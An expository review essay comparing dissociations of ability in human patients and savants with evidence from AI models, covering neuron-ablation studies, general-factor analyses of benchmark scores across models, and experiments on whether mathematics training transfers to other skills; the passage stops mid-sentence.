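Christopher, a British savant, was also better at some parts of language than others. The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli found that he could read, write or speak more than 15 languages, though he could not look after himself and scored far below average on most non-verbal tests. He learned vocabulary and word endings remarkably fast, but his sentences in foreign languages tended to follow English word order.

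People with hyperlexia can read words aloud without understanding them. Davies describes a patient, GR, with nearly the opposite problem. After a missile injury, he read "daughter" as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman", which shows he had grasped something of each word's meaning without being able to sound it out. The two cases suggest that there are separate routes from print to sound and from print to meaning. But the comparison is imperfect, because GR was a skilled reader before his injury, while a child with hyperlexia is still learning to read.

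Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, shows how easily researchers can overstate a dissociation. In the late 1980s, Ursula Bellugi and colleagues described teenagers with the syndrome who had IQs of around 50 and could hardly copy a simple drawing, but spoke in fluent, complex sentences. Some psychologists concluded that language could develop normally without general intelligence.

The psychologist Steven Pinker then compared Williams syndrome with specific language impairment, in which children have unusual difficulty with language. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002) explain his reasoning in *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?* Children with the language impairment rarely apply the "add -ed" rule to new verbs, while children with Williams syndrome apply it freely but struggle with exceptions such as "went". Pinker called this a "genetic double dissociation"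 between a mechanism for rules and a memory for exceptions.

Later studies weakened both claims. In 2001, Michael Thomas and colleagues found that people with Williams syndrome had no special difficulty with exceptions when compared with others at the same level of language development. The Williams group was also somewhat worse at applying the rule to invented verbs. In a 2007 review, Jon Brock concluded that most language skills in Williams syndrome are about what one would expect from the person's non-verbal ability. Language had looked intact mainly because researchers compared it with very poor drawing and spatial skills.

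### Damaged networks and misleading labels

Some patients read abstract words better than concrete ones. One such patient, CAV, read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words correctly, while another patient, PW, read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words correctly. Because the two patients show opposite patterns, it would be natural to infer separate systems for abstract and concrete words.

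Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, produced the same kind of pattern in a simulated neural network with no such systems. *Commentary on Thomas*, by James McClelland and Gary Lupyan, explains how the network worked. Plaut trained it to get from a word's spelling to its meaning, and gave concrete words more features of meaning than abstract ones. One set of connections carried information forward from the spelling, and another looped back so that the features of a meaning reinforced each other. Because concrete words had more features, they gained more from the loops and depended less on the forward connections. Damage to the forward connections mainly hurt abstract words, and damage to the loops mainly hurt concrete words.

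Plaut's result is a serious problem for naming a mechanism after a test, but less of a problem for the weaker claim that the patients had damage to different things. The network did have two sets of connections with different functions. The double dissociation was a clue to that difference, and would have misled only a researcher who called one set "the abstract-word module".

Double dissociations can also arise by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single route and a single mechanism, in which apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. If researchers damage such a network at random many times, a few damaged copies will be unusually bad at one kind of item and a few at another. Psychologists who examine hundreds of patients and publish the two most extreme can likewise mistake chance differences for evidence of separate mechanisms.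 They can guard against this by retesting the patients and checking whether similar damage produces the same pattern in other people.

Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, cannot reliably uncover the structure of the mind, and that researchers must judge each case on its merits. Davies defends the method but agrees with much of this, since he never regarded double dissociation as proof.

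### Why a developing mind is different

A stroke damages a mind that has already developed, whereas a child with autism or Williams syndrome develops differently from the start. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith argue that many psychologists ignore this difference and assume *residual normality*, meaning that one part fails to develop while the rest develops as usual.

Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith used simple neural networks to test the assumption of residual normality, which is that when one part of a mind is impaired, the rest still develops normally. They damaged some networks before training and others afterwards, and the effects could be very different. When the damage came before training, the remaining parts learned to compensate or changed in other ways, so they no longer did what they would have done in an undamaged network. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith conclude that residual normality is possible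 only under precise conditions, which many developmental disorders probably don't meet.

The psychologists Nancy Jackson and Max Coltheart defended the older approach in 2001. They argued that researchers can ask what is wrong with a person's reading now, regardless of whether the original cause was a gene, a stroke or poor teaching. This is reasonable for describing how someone reads, but it doesn't justify treating the person's other abilities as a sample of the normal mind. Müller (2003), in *Weak evidence for a strong case against modularity in developmental disorders*, also rejected residual normality, though he was disappointed by the evidence that Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith chose. Other commentators defended the assumption and said that no developmental disorder had been shown to produce a fundamentally different mental architecture.

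Most savants were born with their condition, so this objection applies to them. NP's piano memory shows that someone with very little speech can master tonal music, but it doesn't show that every mind has a separate music system that would work just as well without language, because NP's musical ability may have developed differently from other people's.

### Language and thought in AI models

Mahowald, Blank, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2023; journal version 2024) apply this reasoning to AI most explicitly in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. They distinguish *formal* linguistic competence, knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, from *functional* competence, the ability to use language in the world. Functional competence includes reasoning, factual knowledge and understanding other people. They based the distinction on evidence that the human brain uses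 different mechanisms for the two. They found that language models were surprisingly good at formal competence but unreliable at functional competence.

That was a fair description of early models such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which each question came in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A model scored only if it got both right, so guessing would give 25%. GPT-2 scored 77% on language tasks but only 3% on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 5% on physical reasoning and 9% on social reasoning. It scored below chance on the reasoning tasks because it usually preferred the same answer to both versions.

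Six newer models, from 2024 and early 2025, averaged between 81% and 85% in all four areas. Han and colleagues chose tasks that most of these models could do, so the scores don't show that the models were equally good at everything. But the wide gap between fluent language and basic reasoning had disappeared, and the strongest models of 2026 reason far better than these six.

Mahowald and colleagues also suggested that a model might need specialised mechanisms for language, distinct from those for reasoning, to use language as people do. Researchers can test this claim about a model's internals by disabling some of its artificial neurons, the small units that each pass on a number.

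AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed a method from brain scanning. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and picked out the 1% of units that responded most strongly to the real sentences. When they disabled these units in one model, it continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool". When they instead disabled the same number of random units, it wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Disabling the selected units impaired language in all ten models they tested this way. But using comparable searches, they found specialised units for demanding reasoning in only three of ten models, and for social reasoning in only four.

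The result also differed from aphasia in that Varley's patients could still do arithmetic, whereas a model without its language units could no longer do any task presented in words. A person can look at a written sum or a puzzle made of shapes, but these models took in everything as text.

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) doubt that AlKhamissi and colleagues had found a language system. A few units in these models have values up to 20 times larger than those of other units in the same layer, so a search for strong responses is likely to pick them. Setting such units to zero could wreck a model regardless of what they normally do.

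Hanna and colleagues instead looked for *circuits*, small sets of connections that can do a task almost as well as the whole model. They compared ten tasks in five models. Circuits for two formal language tasks shared about 15% of their combined connections, while a formal and a functional circuit shared about 11%, so there was no single language region. But when they ran each circuit on the other tasks, formal circuits did better on formal tasks than on functional ones. Performance across tasks therefore showed a separation that was nearly absent from the overlap figures, though both are reasonable measures.

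Han and colleagues found a much clearer separation in larger models. For each of 46 tasks, they identified the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to distinguishing the two versions of a question. They then disrupted those neurons while the model did a different task.

| Neurons disrupted | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the same area | Accuracy lost in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
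| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Disrupting neurons from the three reasoning areas lowered scores on language tasks by only about 0.4 points. Language and reasoning can therefore each be impaired in the same model while largely sparing the other, although the result for social reasoning was not statistically significant. The researchers also read one model's writing and found that it made grammatical mistakes but largely kept its reasoning when its language neurons were disrupted, and wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions when its physical-reasoning neurons were. Someone judging the model's advice by its writing could therefore have rejected advice that would work or trusted advice that wouldn't.

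The size of these effects depends on how the researchers disrupted the neurons. They replaced each neuron's value with the one it would have had on the other version of the question, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer. When they used each neuron's average value instead, the pattern remained, but in one model the drop on language tasks shrank from 19.6 points to 6.2, and the drop on physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8.

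The separation also fades as researchers disable more of the model. When Han and colleagues disrupted 5% of the neurons in that model, accuracy fell by 43 points within an area and by nearly 17 points outside it. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports a similar pattern for grammar. Disabling the top 0.5% of grammar units lowered performance by 5.3 points, compared with 1.0 for random units. At 5%, the drops were 15.2 points for grammar units and 12.7 for random ones. A small group of units seems to be specialised, while many others contribute to several abilities.

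AlKhamissi et al. and Han et al. probably disabled different things under the name of "language". A model may need the units that respond to any sentence just to read a question. Neurons that help it choose between "this hat" and "these hats" handle a much smaller part of language, and a model can lose them and still understand a question about physics. Plaut's network is a reason not to assume that two such sets belong to one module because they share a label.

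Even two languages don't separate cleanly. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes an attempt to disable Chinese and English separately in 17 models. Disabling Chinese-selective neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but disabling English-selective neurons reliably hurt English more than Chinese in only five. The results also changed when the researchers used a different measure of a neuron's importance.

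### What carries over from brains to trained networks

The argument about Ana and Ben applies unchanged to AI models, because it concerns only scores. If each of two models beats the other at some task, a single level of capability can't determine their scores on both tasks. Plaut's objection also applies, since his evidence came from a neural network.

In some ways, AI models are better subjects than patients. Psychologists have to assume that brain damage removes parts of the mind without adding or rearranging any. In a model that is no longer learning, this is true. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) points out that researchers can also make the damage exact, verify it and repeat it. They can disable random units for comparison and test every pair of tasks instead of relying on a few striking cases. Their main new problem is that an artificial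 change may push a model into a state that never occurs in normal use.

Other parts of the human argument depend on people's brains being similar. Anyone who combines the cases of HM and KF assumes that both men's memories worked the same way before their injuries. Two AI models may have different designs and training, so a part found in one might not exist in the other. Han and colleagues found a similar organisation in all six of their models, but all six were transformers, the design behind most language models, and had learned to predict text.

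Biological explanations for separate systems may not apply to these models either. One theory is that specialised brain areas save energy because only some have to be active at once. But training did not reward the models for keeping neurons inactive. Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation instead prevents interference between different computations and between different skills as they are learned.

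Comparisons between finished models usually don't involve damage. A model that codes very well but can't count shapes may never have acquired a working counting system, and it probably hasn't lost one. GPT-2, for example, never acquired much reasoning, and Han and colleagues found no clear separation between kinds of reasoning in it. A model with such a gap is more like a person with a developmental condition than a patient after a stroke. Its other abilities developed alongside the weakness, so researchers can't assume that they work as they would in a model without it.

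Researchers also can't infer from separate mechanisms whether scores will be related across models. An injury can affect naming and repetition differently in an individual patient, yet scores for the two abilities correlated at 0.73 in the group of 30, perhaps because larger injuries tended to harm both. Similarly, a developer that uses more data and computing power may improve language, reasoning and coding together, even if each relies mostly on different neurons.

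## Whether AI abilities rise and fall together

Psychologists discovered the positive manifold by giving the same tests to many people. Researchers can look for the same pattern in AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. If the models that code best also tend to be best at mathematics and science, the scores will correlate, even if the skills rely on different neurons.

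Most studies have found that AI scores on different tests correlate more strongly than human scores do. But much of this correlation comes from comparing new models with old ones and large models with small ones. Weaknesses that all models share also don't show up in the correlations.

### How researchers extract a general factor

Researchers start with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't count for more. They look for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, which statisticians call the *first principal component*. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights alone would raise the variance.

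Suppose that there are *k* benchmarks and every pair correlates at *r*. No benchmark then deserves more weight than another, so each gets 1/√*k*, and the total has a variance of 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. The whole table has a variance of *k*, one unit for each benchmark. The component's share therefore follows the same formula as for a battery of human tests, (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*, which can also be written as

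*r* + (1 − *r*) / *k*.

With four benchmarks that correlate at 0.90, the component's share is 92.5%. This share is the sum of *r*, which reflects what the benchmarks have in common, and (1 − *r*)/*k*, where *k* is the number of benchmarks. The second term is there because the component also absorbs some of what is peculiar to each benchmark. It grows as *k* shrinks, so small tables inflate the share.

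*Factor analysis* is a related method that tries to leave out the bonus. In its simplest version, it assumes that

score = loading × general ability + remainder,

where the remainders on different benchmarks are unrelated. If all the correlations equal *r*, the general factor's share is simply *r*. This makes it possible to compare studies that use different methods. A component that carries 90% of the variance in five benchmarks implies an average correlation of about 0.875, while a factor that carries 75% implies one of about 0.75.

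*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extremes. In one, each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability, as many leaderboards implicitly assume. In the other, one ability explains every correlation between benchmarks. To decide how many factors a table of scores supports, researchers often use *parallel analysis*. They shuffle each column many times, so that any remaining correlation is due to chance, and keep only the factors that are larger than nearly all those from the shuffled tables.

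### One large factor in most studies

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models from a public leaderboard. They began with 3,862 but removed those that seemed too similar to others. Each model had scores on 12 tests, mainly of mathematics, reading and factual knowledge. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in scores.

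Human test scores correlate less strongly than AI scores partly because they contain more random error, which lowers correlations. People get tired or distracted, whereas a model can answer 10,000 questions without tiring. Reliability measures how free a test is from such error, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of the parts of an IQ test at roughly 0.75 to 0.80 in practice, while their AI tests had a median of 0.97. If the human tests were as reliable as the AI tests, their average correlation with each other would rise to about 0.6.

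The choice of tests probably explains more of the difference. Nine of the 12 came from the same collection of exam questions. The three knowledge tests correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99, so they measured nearly the same thing. None of the 12 used pictures or measured spatial ability. A single factor also fitted the scores poorly, so the researchers had to add a smaller one for knowledge and reading.

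Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement (what a model has already learned). They lean towards achievement, because a test of intelligence needs unfamiliar problems. Their factor might therefore reflect how much useful material each model learned in training.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found an even larger factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, and parallel analysis supported no second one. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one component accounted for almost 70% of the variance, although two more were larger than chance would produce.

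Subject matter seems to make little difference to how closely benchmarks agree. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects, and compared how each pair ranked the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different ones. Epoch AI's method note reverses these figures, probably by mistake, since two mathematics tests should agree more than a mathematics test and a coding test. Some individual correlations could be far off, because a pair of benchmarks needed only five models in common. With five models, only perfect agreement in rank would be statistically significant.

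An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), reached a different conclusion. It analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, which accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. The language-modelling factor came mostly from tests of how well a model predicts the next word of ordinary text, which later studies usually leave out.

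Burnell and colleagues provided the main early evidence for separate AI abilities, but even they found that most scores rise together. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Their three factors also overlapped, with comprehension correlating at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. They had barely more models than tasks, and they acknowledged that their three-factor solution fitted the data poorly.

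### The effect of release date

A psychologist who gave the same tests to children aged six to sixteen would find a very large general factor, because older children do better at almost everything. IQ tests avoid this problem by comparing children of the same age. Studies of AI often combine models released years apart, so they can have the same problem.

One Epoch AI benchmark includes models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order. Another Epoch AI benchmark includes only models released since December 2024, so its ranking is more likely to differ from those of other tests.

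Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for 39 models, 19 of which had results on all five of his main benchmarks. These covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance, but release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark's scores.

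A trend that strong could produce a general factor by itself. Suppose that release date accounts for 60% of the variance on every benchmark, and that models released on the same day have unrelated strengths. The benchmarks would still correlate at 0.60. With five benchmarks, the first principal component would account for 68% of the variance, which is more than the general factor usually accounts for in people.

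To remove the trend, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model was above or below it. All ten correlations remained positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. A model that was good at school arithmetic for its release date also tended to be good at graduate-level science, though their correlation was the weakest, at 0.47. The straight line may not have removed the whole trend, because progress sped up in the middle of 2024. But the first component also accounted for 77% of the variance among seven models released between April and September of that year, which differences in release date can't easily explain.

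### The effect of size and shared data

Larger models also tend to do better at most tasks. Researchers usually measure size by the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. In Ilić and Gignac's data, size correlated at 0.54 with the general factor.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor mostly reflects model size. He analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm, recommending films and tracking shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 when he controlled for size. The drop is substantial, but the remaining correlation is about as strong as the average between human mental tests.

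Kearns also found that one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance his factors explained, disappeared in the model he prefers. The three largest factors in that model accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. He concludes that adding size to the analysis shows that the dominant factor is an illusion.

His own comparisons suggest that an S-shaped curve, not size, broke up the dominant factor. His preferred model includes size, but it also assumes that scores follow this curve as ability rises, instead of a straight line. When he used the curve without size, the three factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly the same as with size included. The new factors could also correlate with each other, so a common ability might still lie behind them.

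In the same thesis, Kearns found that models' results on other tasks predicted their scores on a given task much better than their size did. He left out one task at a time, fitted his equations to the lowest-scoring 80% of models on it, and predicted the scores of the rest. When he used size alone, the average squared error was 3.56. Using results on the other 18 tasks, with his preferred method, reduced the error to 1.16 and gave better predictions for every task.

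The general factor can be real even if size is one of its causes. If larger models are better at both coding and mathematics, a high coding score is still evidence of mathematical skill. Controlling for size is useful mainly for testing whether this also holds between models of the same size.

The effect of shared training data is harder to separate from other causes of correlated abilities. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A model that absorbs more of that text will probably know more history and more programming, even if knowing history doesn't help anyone program. Krakauer points out that the correlations may therefore come from the data rather than a shared mechanism. To tell these apart, researchers would need to train models on deliberately different material, because factor analysis only describes finished models.

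The choice of benchmarks may also matter. When Krakauer added a harder general-knowledge test to his other five, only nine models had complete results, and the first component's share of the variance dropped from 90% to 62%. The correlation between the new test and programming was only 0.04. Because the sample and the tests changed together, we can't tell which caused the drop.

Epoch AI's results also vary. An average correlation of 0.73 implies that the first component explains at least 73% of the variance, but in a separate analysis Epoch AI found that it explained about half. For that analysis, Epoch AI used only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from those of similar models. The strength of the general factor depends heavily on such choices.

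### Whether the general factor is getting weaker

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked in 2023 and early 2024, when developers were all building bigger models in much the same way, and then declined as they began to specialise. He divided the models by release date and analysed each group on four benchmarks, leaving out graduate-level science.

| Release dates | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
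|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last figure, 64%, rests on only four models. Krakauer says that the second factor he sees there can't be confirmed statistically, but four models are too few to reliably establish even one. When he shuffled the scores of the seven models from mid-2024, the first component explained more than 64% of the variance about one time in twenty. With only four models, this would happen more often, so the 64% is compatible with a strong general factor, a weak one or none.

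The fall from 92% to 80% has better support, and on all five benchmarks the share fell from 92% to 77%. But specialisation is only one possible cause. The second group of models spans 13 months and the third spans about six, so differences in release date inflate the earlier figure more. The average score on the five benchmarks also rose from 59% to 80%, which left less room for models to differ.

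Correlations between benchmarks fall when models differ less in general ability, even if no model becomes more specialised. Suppose that each score on four benchmarks is the sum of general ability, with a standard deviation of 3, and an independent ability specific to that benchmark, with a standard deviation of 1. The benchmarks then correlate at 0.90, and the first principal component explains 92.5% of the variance. If the standard deviation of general ability is only 1 in a later group of models, and the specific abilities vary as much as before, the correlation falls to 0.50 and the component's share to 62.5%.

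Krakauer also looked for specialisation apart from the general factor. He subtracted the first component from the scores of his 19 models on five benchmarks and correlated the remainders between benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off, in which a gain in one kind of ability reduces another.

But the method would give nearly the same average for any group of models. All five benchmarks had almost equal weights, so subtracting the component was much like subtracting each model's own average, which leaves scores that add up to roughly zero for each model. In the same way, a student who scores above their own average in French must score below it in at least one other subject.

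If there are *k* leftovers, each rescaled to a variance of 1, and *c* is the average correlation between them, the variance of their sum is *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*c*. Leftovers that always add up to zero have a sum with no variance, so

*c* = −1 / (*k* − 1).

With five benchmarks, *c* is −0.25, almost exactly what Krakauer found. The average is therefore very weak evidence of hidden specialisation.

In the leftovers, competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science (0.59) and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), while arithmetic and science had a correlation of −0.80. Models may well differ in whether they are better at difficult reasoning or at routine procedures. But these differences account for only about a tenth of the variance, and the correlation between mathematics and science fell from 0.92 to 0.13 between the second and third groups of models. Parallel analysis did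 not support a second factor in any of Krakauer's seven tests.

A negative leftover correlation also doesn't mean that one skill harms another. Arithmetic and science had the most negative one, yet models that were good at one subject for their release date still tended to be good at the other. Their strengths in the two subjects were less similar than you would expect from their overall scores.

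### Signs of more than one dimension

Epoch AI calls its second component "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are strong at long computer tasks and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. This component is better evidence of specialisation because it comes from more benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, and the five that score lowest all come from OpenAI.

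The component is only borderline statistically significant, though. Two of the five highest-scoring models are versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5, and three of the five lowest are versions of GPT-4o, so the ten models are far from independent. The pattern may mainly reflect the different priorities of two companies. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics alongside its general one, which should make such differences easier to track.

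Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for ten AI models: Raven's matrices, a search for tokens hidden in boxes, and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. Models' overall results on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks, but their results on the picture version of Raven's correlated at only 0.09. A plausible explanation is that the picture version tests a visual ability that standard benchmarks barely measure, though with so few models the true correlation could be much higher.

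Additional dimensions are much easier to see when people take the tests too. The four-axis version of the Epoch index, from August 2026, includes people at several levels of expertise. Its axes are abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-and-answer tests. The best models are above people at every level on scientific knowledge but still below human experts on abstract puzzles. A skilled person without specialist training scored 22% on the science questions, slightly worse than guessing.

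The four axes predict missing scores far better than a single axis. But only 6% of the cells in the table contain a score, and the average test-taker has about six. At first, different runs of the analysis produced different axes. The researchers got a consistent set only by assuming that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything, and that a new model in a series is usually better than the one before. Even then, four of the ten runs placed people differently from the rest, mainly on long practical tasks. The index is good evidence that measuring people and models takes more than one scale, but it gives little evidence that four is the right number.

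### Weaknesses that models share

Vision is the clearest weakness that models share. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models questions that people find easy, and problems with visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Extra time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on every try and on close variants of the same question.

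Other tests are harder for AI models. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failures by 24 models on 522 visual tasks. If every model tried every task once, they failed about two thirds of the time. Errors about what was visible in the picture accounted for 53% of the failures, errors about what it only implied for 41%, and faulty logic for 5%.

The models also failed in similar ways. When at least five models got a task wrong, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. *HumanSightBench* also reports consistent weaknesses across its 2,876 questions, which were chosen because people can answer them easily.

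Haznitrama and colleagues compared their ten models with small groups of people. People averaged 81% on the picture version of Raven's in earlier research, but nine people who tried a version made of letters and symbols scored about 44%. The models generally did better with text than with pictures. In the search for hidden tokens, people mainly had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened. The models had a written or visual record of every move, but several still scored close to zero on the hardest picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the same pictures.

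The researchers also checked whether models and people found the same versions of the tests difficult. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had a pattern of difficulty that matched people's about as well as people matched each other. For the other eight models, the correlation with people's pattern was around zero or negative.

Such gaps can close quickly. SimpleBench has more than 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, on which nine people averaged 83.7%. A claim on its website that people outperformed every model, including a version of Claude Fable that scored 81.9%, is now crossed out. The human sample was tiny, so it is uncertain exactly when models caught up. But a list of things people can do and models can't is likely to go out of date soon.

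### Whether any model is a savant

A psychologist can give IQ tests to thousands of people who have different genes and upbringings and who weren't designed to do well on the tests. By contrast, a handful of companies build most leading AI models, often by improving an earlier one. Those companies also know which benchmarks their customers look at. Krakauer points out that developers optimise for those benchmarks and that researchers design new ones with current models in mind.

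A general factor among models partly reflects how companies behave, so the correlations fit both Epoch AI's "deep" world and its "contingent" one.

Many models on public leaderboards are modified copies of others, so a sample of hundreds may include only a few dozen that were developed independently. Ilić and Gignac discarded 85% of their original sample for this reason, although they got very similar results with larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models.

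Still, the general factor in the data suggests that few models are savants, meaning models that are far better at one kind of task than is typical for their overall level. If scores on two benchmarks follow bell curves and correlate at 0.73, only about one model in 44,000 would be three standard deviations better on the first benchmark than on the second. If the correlation were 0.5, as it is for many human tests, about one in 740 would be.

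This calculation understates how uneven models are, because the standard deviation covers old and new models of every size. Among models of the same size, Kearns's average correlation of 0.48 would allow gaps between a model's scores about as large as those between an ordinary person's test scores. Those gaps are considerable, but most people who have them are not savants. The strongest specialisation in the data is "Claudiness", which Epoch AI could barely distinguish from chance.

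The studies leave out the most obvious examples of uneven ability. AlphaGo would be an extreme savant, but the studies don't include it because it can't take a history exam or write a program. Their results apply only to models built to do many things.

Compared with people, many of these general-purpose models look like savants. Claude Fable 5, for example, codes very well but failed nearly all of the visual puzzles that people found easy. But a profile that is unusual in people can be common among AI models, so Claude Fable 5 would be a savant among models only if its rivals had solved many more of the puzzles.

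To find a savant among general-purpose models, researchers would need to compare models of similar size and release date on tests that developers had not prepared for. The existing tables include few models that closely matched and even fewer tests of that kind, so researchers can't use them to rule out a model with one exceptional skill that nobody has thought to measure.

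## Whether training one AI skill changes others, and whether a skill can be removed alone

Correlations between AI models' scores on different skills can't show whether learning one skill improves another, because a developer may have worked on both. Researchers can find out for a particular model by changing one skill and measuring the rest. For example, they can train a copy of the model further on mathematics alone, then give the copy and the original the same coding test. Both have the same design, size and earlier training, so any reliable difference in coding must come from the extra training. Researchers can also leave a subject out of a model's training and check what else it fails to learn.

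Such experiments also show which skill affects which, unlike a correlation. For example, training on mathematics may improve coding even if training on coding does not improve mathematics. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates a statistical lower limit on a model's accuracy in one subject after training in another. Training on mathematics raised the limit for general reasoning by 25.9 points, the largest gain between any two subjects. Training on SQL, a language for querying databases, lowered the limit for mathematics by 4 points.

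### Attached tools and integrated skills

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described two ways a model could be superhuman at a narrow skill. His example was writing extremely fast programs for graphics chips, which run most AI models.

The skill might work like a weak, specialised AI attached to the model. The part that writes the programs could then make little use of the model's other knowledge, and what it learned would be of little use elsewhere. People could use the same tool and get most of the benefit, though less quickly and smoothly than the model.

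Alternatively, the skill might be integrated with everything else the model knows. The model would write fast programs by combining general intelligence, specialised knowledge and clever strategies, some of which also work in other fields. With a little practice, it could apply what it had learned to a very different field at least as well as a human with the same expertise.

Greenblatt's test is whether anyone could split the skill off into a weak model. If the skill is an attached tool, a small model trained only on that task should do it about as well. If the skill is integrated, the small model will either be much worse at the task or be quite capable in general. AlphaGo shows that a system can play Go at a superhuman level without general ability. But a successful split would not prove that the larger model used the skill in isolation, since two systems can do the same task in different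 ways.

Greenblatt thought that the leading models of the time were much closer to having attached tools than integrated skills, especially in areas that developers had trained heavily, such as competitive programming. Calendar calculators who remember dates well but have no general memory advantage seem similar. Greenblatt expects models to integrate their skills more as they improve. He expects integration to be the better description by the time AI can do virtually all human cognitive work, though models may still be somewhat worse than people at connecting what they learn. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, predicts that models will be superhuman at engineering for large groups of graphics chips within a few years, but doubts that this will make them "dramatically different in nature".

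Greenblatt offered little evidence that skills are becoming more integrated. He cited a study in which models could describe habits they had picked up in training. A commenter objected that a model might know it was a specialist without being able to use its speciality elsewhere. The commenter also noted that the study covered only two models. Greenblatt partly agreed, but said he relied more on his general impression of how well models did at tasks they had not been trained on.

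But nobody outside a lab knows what those tasks are. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, was surprisingly good at GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a photograph was taken. This might have been a by-product of general training, or OpenAI could easily have trained o3 on the game using photographs with location data from the web. One participant in the discussion guessed that it had. *Let's teach an LLM to play a game* (2026) proposes avoiding the problem with new variants of games, starting with one that the model can't reliably solve above a certain level of complexity.

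Researchers can also avoid much of it by training an open model themselves. They may not know everything in the model's earlier training data, but the copy they train and the original share that data.

### Models trained only on mathematics

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that were good at mathematics had not improved in other areas. But the models differed in size, design and data, so the researchers then ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba.

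The researchers trained copies of the model on the same mathematics problems in different ways. Some copies learned by imitation, from correct solutions written by a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement learning, writing its own solutions and receiving a reward when the final answer was right. The imitation column below is for the copy that learned from long, step-by-step reasoning.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
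|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Medical questions | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| Planning | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the programming score by 11 points and the science score by 15, without lowering the others. Training by imitation improved mathematics almost as much, but made the model worse at programming and much worse at following instructions.

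Huan and colleagues summarise the spread with a "transferability index":

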